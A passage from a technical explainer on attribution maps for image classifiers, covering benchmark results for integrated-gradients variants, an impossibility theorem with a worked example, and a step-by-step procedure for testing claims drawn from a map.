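| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | −0.13 | 0.22 | 0.980 | 0.780 | 0.985 |
| VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.920 | 0.751 | 0.955 |
| ViT-B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.910 | 0.659 | 0.948 |

On ResNet-50, none of the six methods had a correlation above 0.23 with the measured effects of the parts, and Guided IG's correlation was slightly negative. The methods were much better at responding to a change of class.

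ERIG's ImageNet maps seem close to uniform, so a uniform map is a useful comparison. A uniform map would rank the parts by area, and this ranking could correlate somewhat with their effects if larger parts matter more. But the map would score exactly 0.5 on the class-change test, because any rise or fall would affect every part equally. ERIG's scores of about 0.95 are therefore good evidence that its maps here contain class-specific information.

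FunnyBirds can't show whether a map with less pixel noise is more faithful. It adds up the attributions inside each part, which lets positive and negative speckle cancel, so a very noisy map can get the same part scores as a clean one. The correlations also cover only simple artificial images, and removing one part at a time undervalues parts that provide duplicate evidence.

### The impossibility result

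*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) asks what a user can infer about a network from an attribution alone. Suppose that the user wants to know whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear, in the sense that if a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the attribution of its own term.
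- The class of possible models is rich enough for behaviour near the input to vary independently of behaviour elsewhere, and the baseline lies outside the region the user is asking about. Neural networks easily meet the first part of this condition.

Under these assumptions, no rule for answering the question from the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing. The worst-case rate of correct "yes" answers and the worst-case rate of correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves with 0.5 for each.

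An attribution alone doesn't determine how the output responds to a small change in the input. Let F(x) = x and G(x) = 3x − 2x², with baseline 0 and input 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in each. But at x = 1 the slope of F is 1 and the slope of G is −1. Any rule that infers this slope from the attribution alone must give the same answer for both functions, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

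Choosing a different path does not help, because every path from 0 to 1 gives the same attribution here. Guided IG is not linear in general, but it is linear for sums of one-feature terms, where the path makes no difference, and the theorem needs only that. IDGI and ERIG are not linear even for these sums, so the theorem does not formally cover them. They still fail in the example, because completeness alone determines the attribution when there is only one feature.

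Sarpong and Commey say the result shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That goes beyond the theorem, which concerns what users can infer from complete, linear methods and doesn't rule out methods that give up completeness. The plain gradient, for instance, gives the correct answer to the example's question about small changes.

One reply is that the theorem describes the worst case. It doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like G, and attributions might be informative about most of them. A user who relies on this reply needs evidence from networks similar to the one being explained, which planted features can provide.

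Another view is that integrated gradients was designed to explain how the output changes between the baseline and the input, and an attribution of 1 describes that change correctly for both F and G. The mistake is to read the attribution as describing the effect of small changes at the input. That inference is safer when the baseline is close enough to the input for the function to be nearly linear between them, such as the one Akhtar and Jalwana recommend.

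Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, which can take little compute. A 224 × 224 photograph divides into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so changing each patch in turn requires 196 evaluations, about as many as the gradients needed for one map with 200 steps. However, testing patches separately can miss combinations, and the result still depends on how the user fills the patches.

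### Deciding whether to use a map

Whether an attribution map is good enough depends on its purpose, so an evaluation should start from a specific claim. For example, if the map for a photograph of a sunflower highlights a watermark, the claim might be that the classifier relies on the watermark.

1. State the claim and decide in advance what would count against it. Here, the claim is that removing the watermark lowers the sunflower score by more than removing a similar area elsewhere.
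2. Rule out numerical error by checking completeness where that check is informative, then doubling the number of steps. Reject the map if the highlighted region changes substantially.
3. Compute maps for a network with random weights, and compare the original with a simple edge detector. If either also highlights the watermark just as strongly, the map provides little evidence about what the classifier learned.
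4. Plant a mark of similar size and contrast in the training data, retrain the same type of network, and confirm that it uses the mark. Reject the method for this purpose if its maps usually miss it.
5. Edit the watermark out of many photographs, using at least two kinds of fill, and make matching edits to the background. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.55 without the watermark but only to 0.88 after the background edit, and both fills give similar results, accept the claim. If the scores are 0.86 and 0.85, reject it.
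6. Limit the conclusion to what the edits tested. Repeat the procedure if the network, the type of image or the question changes.
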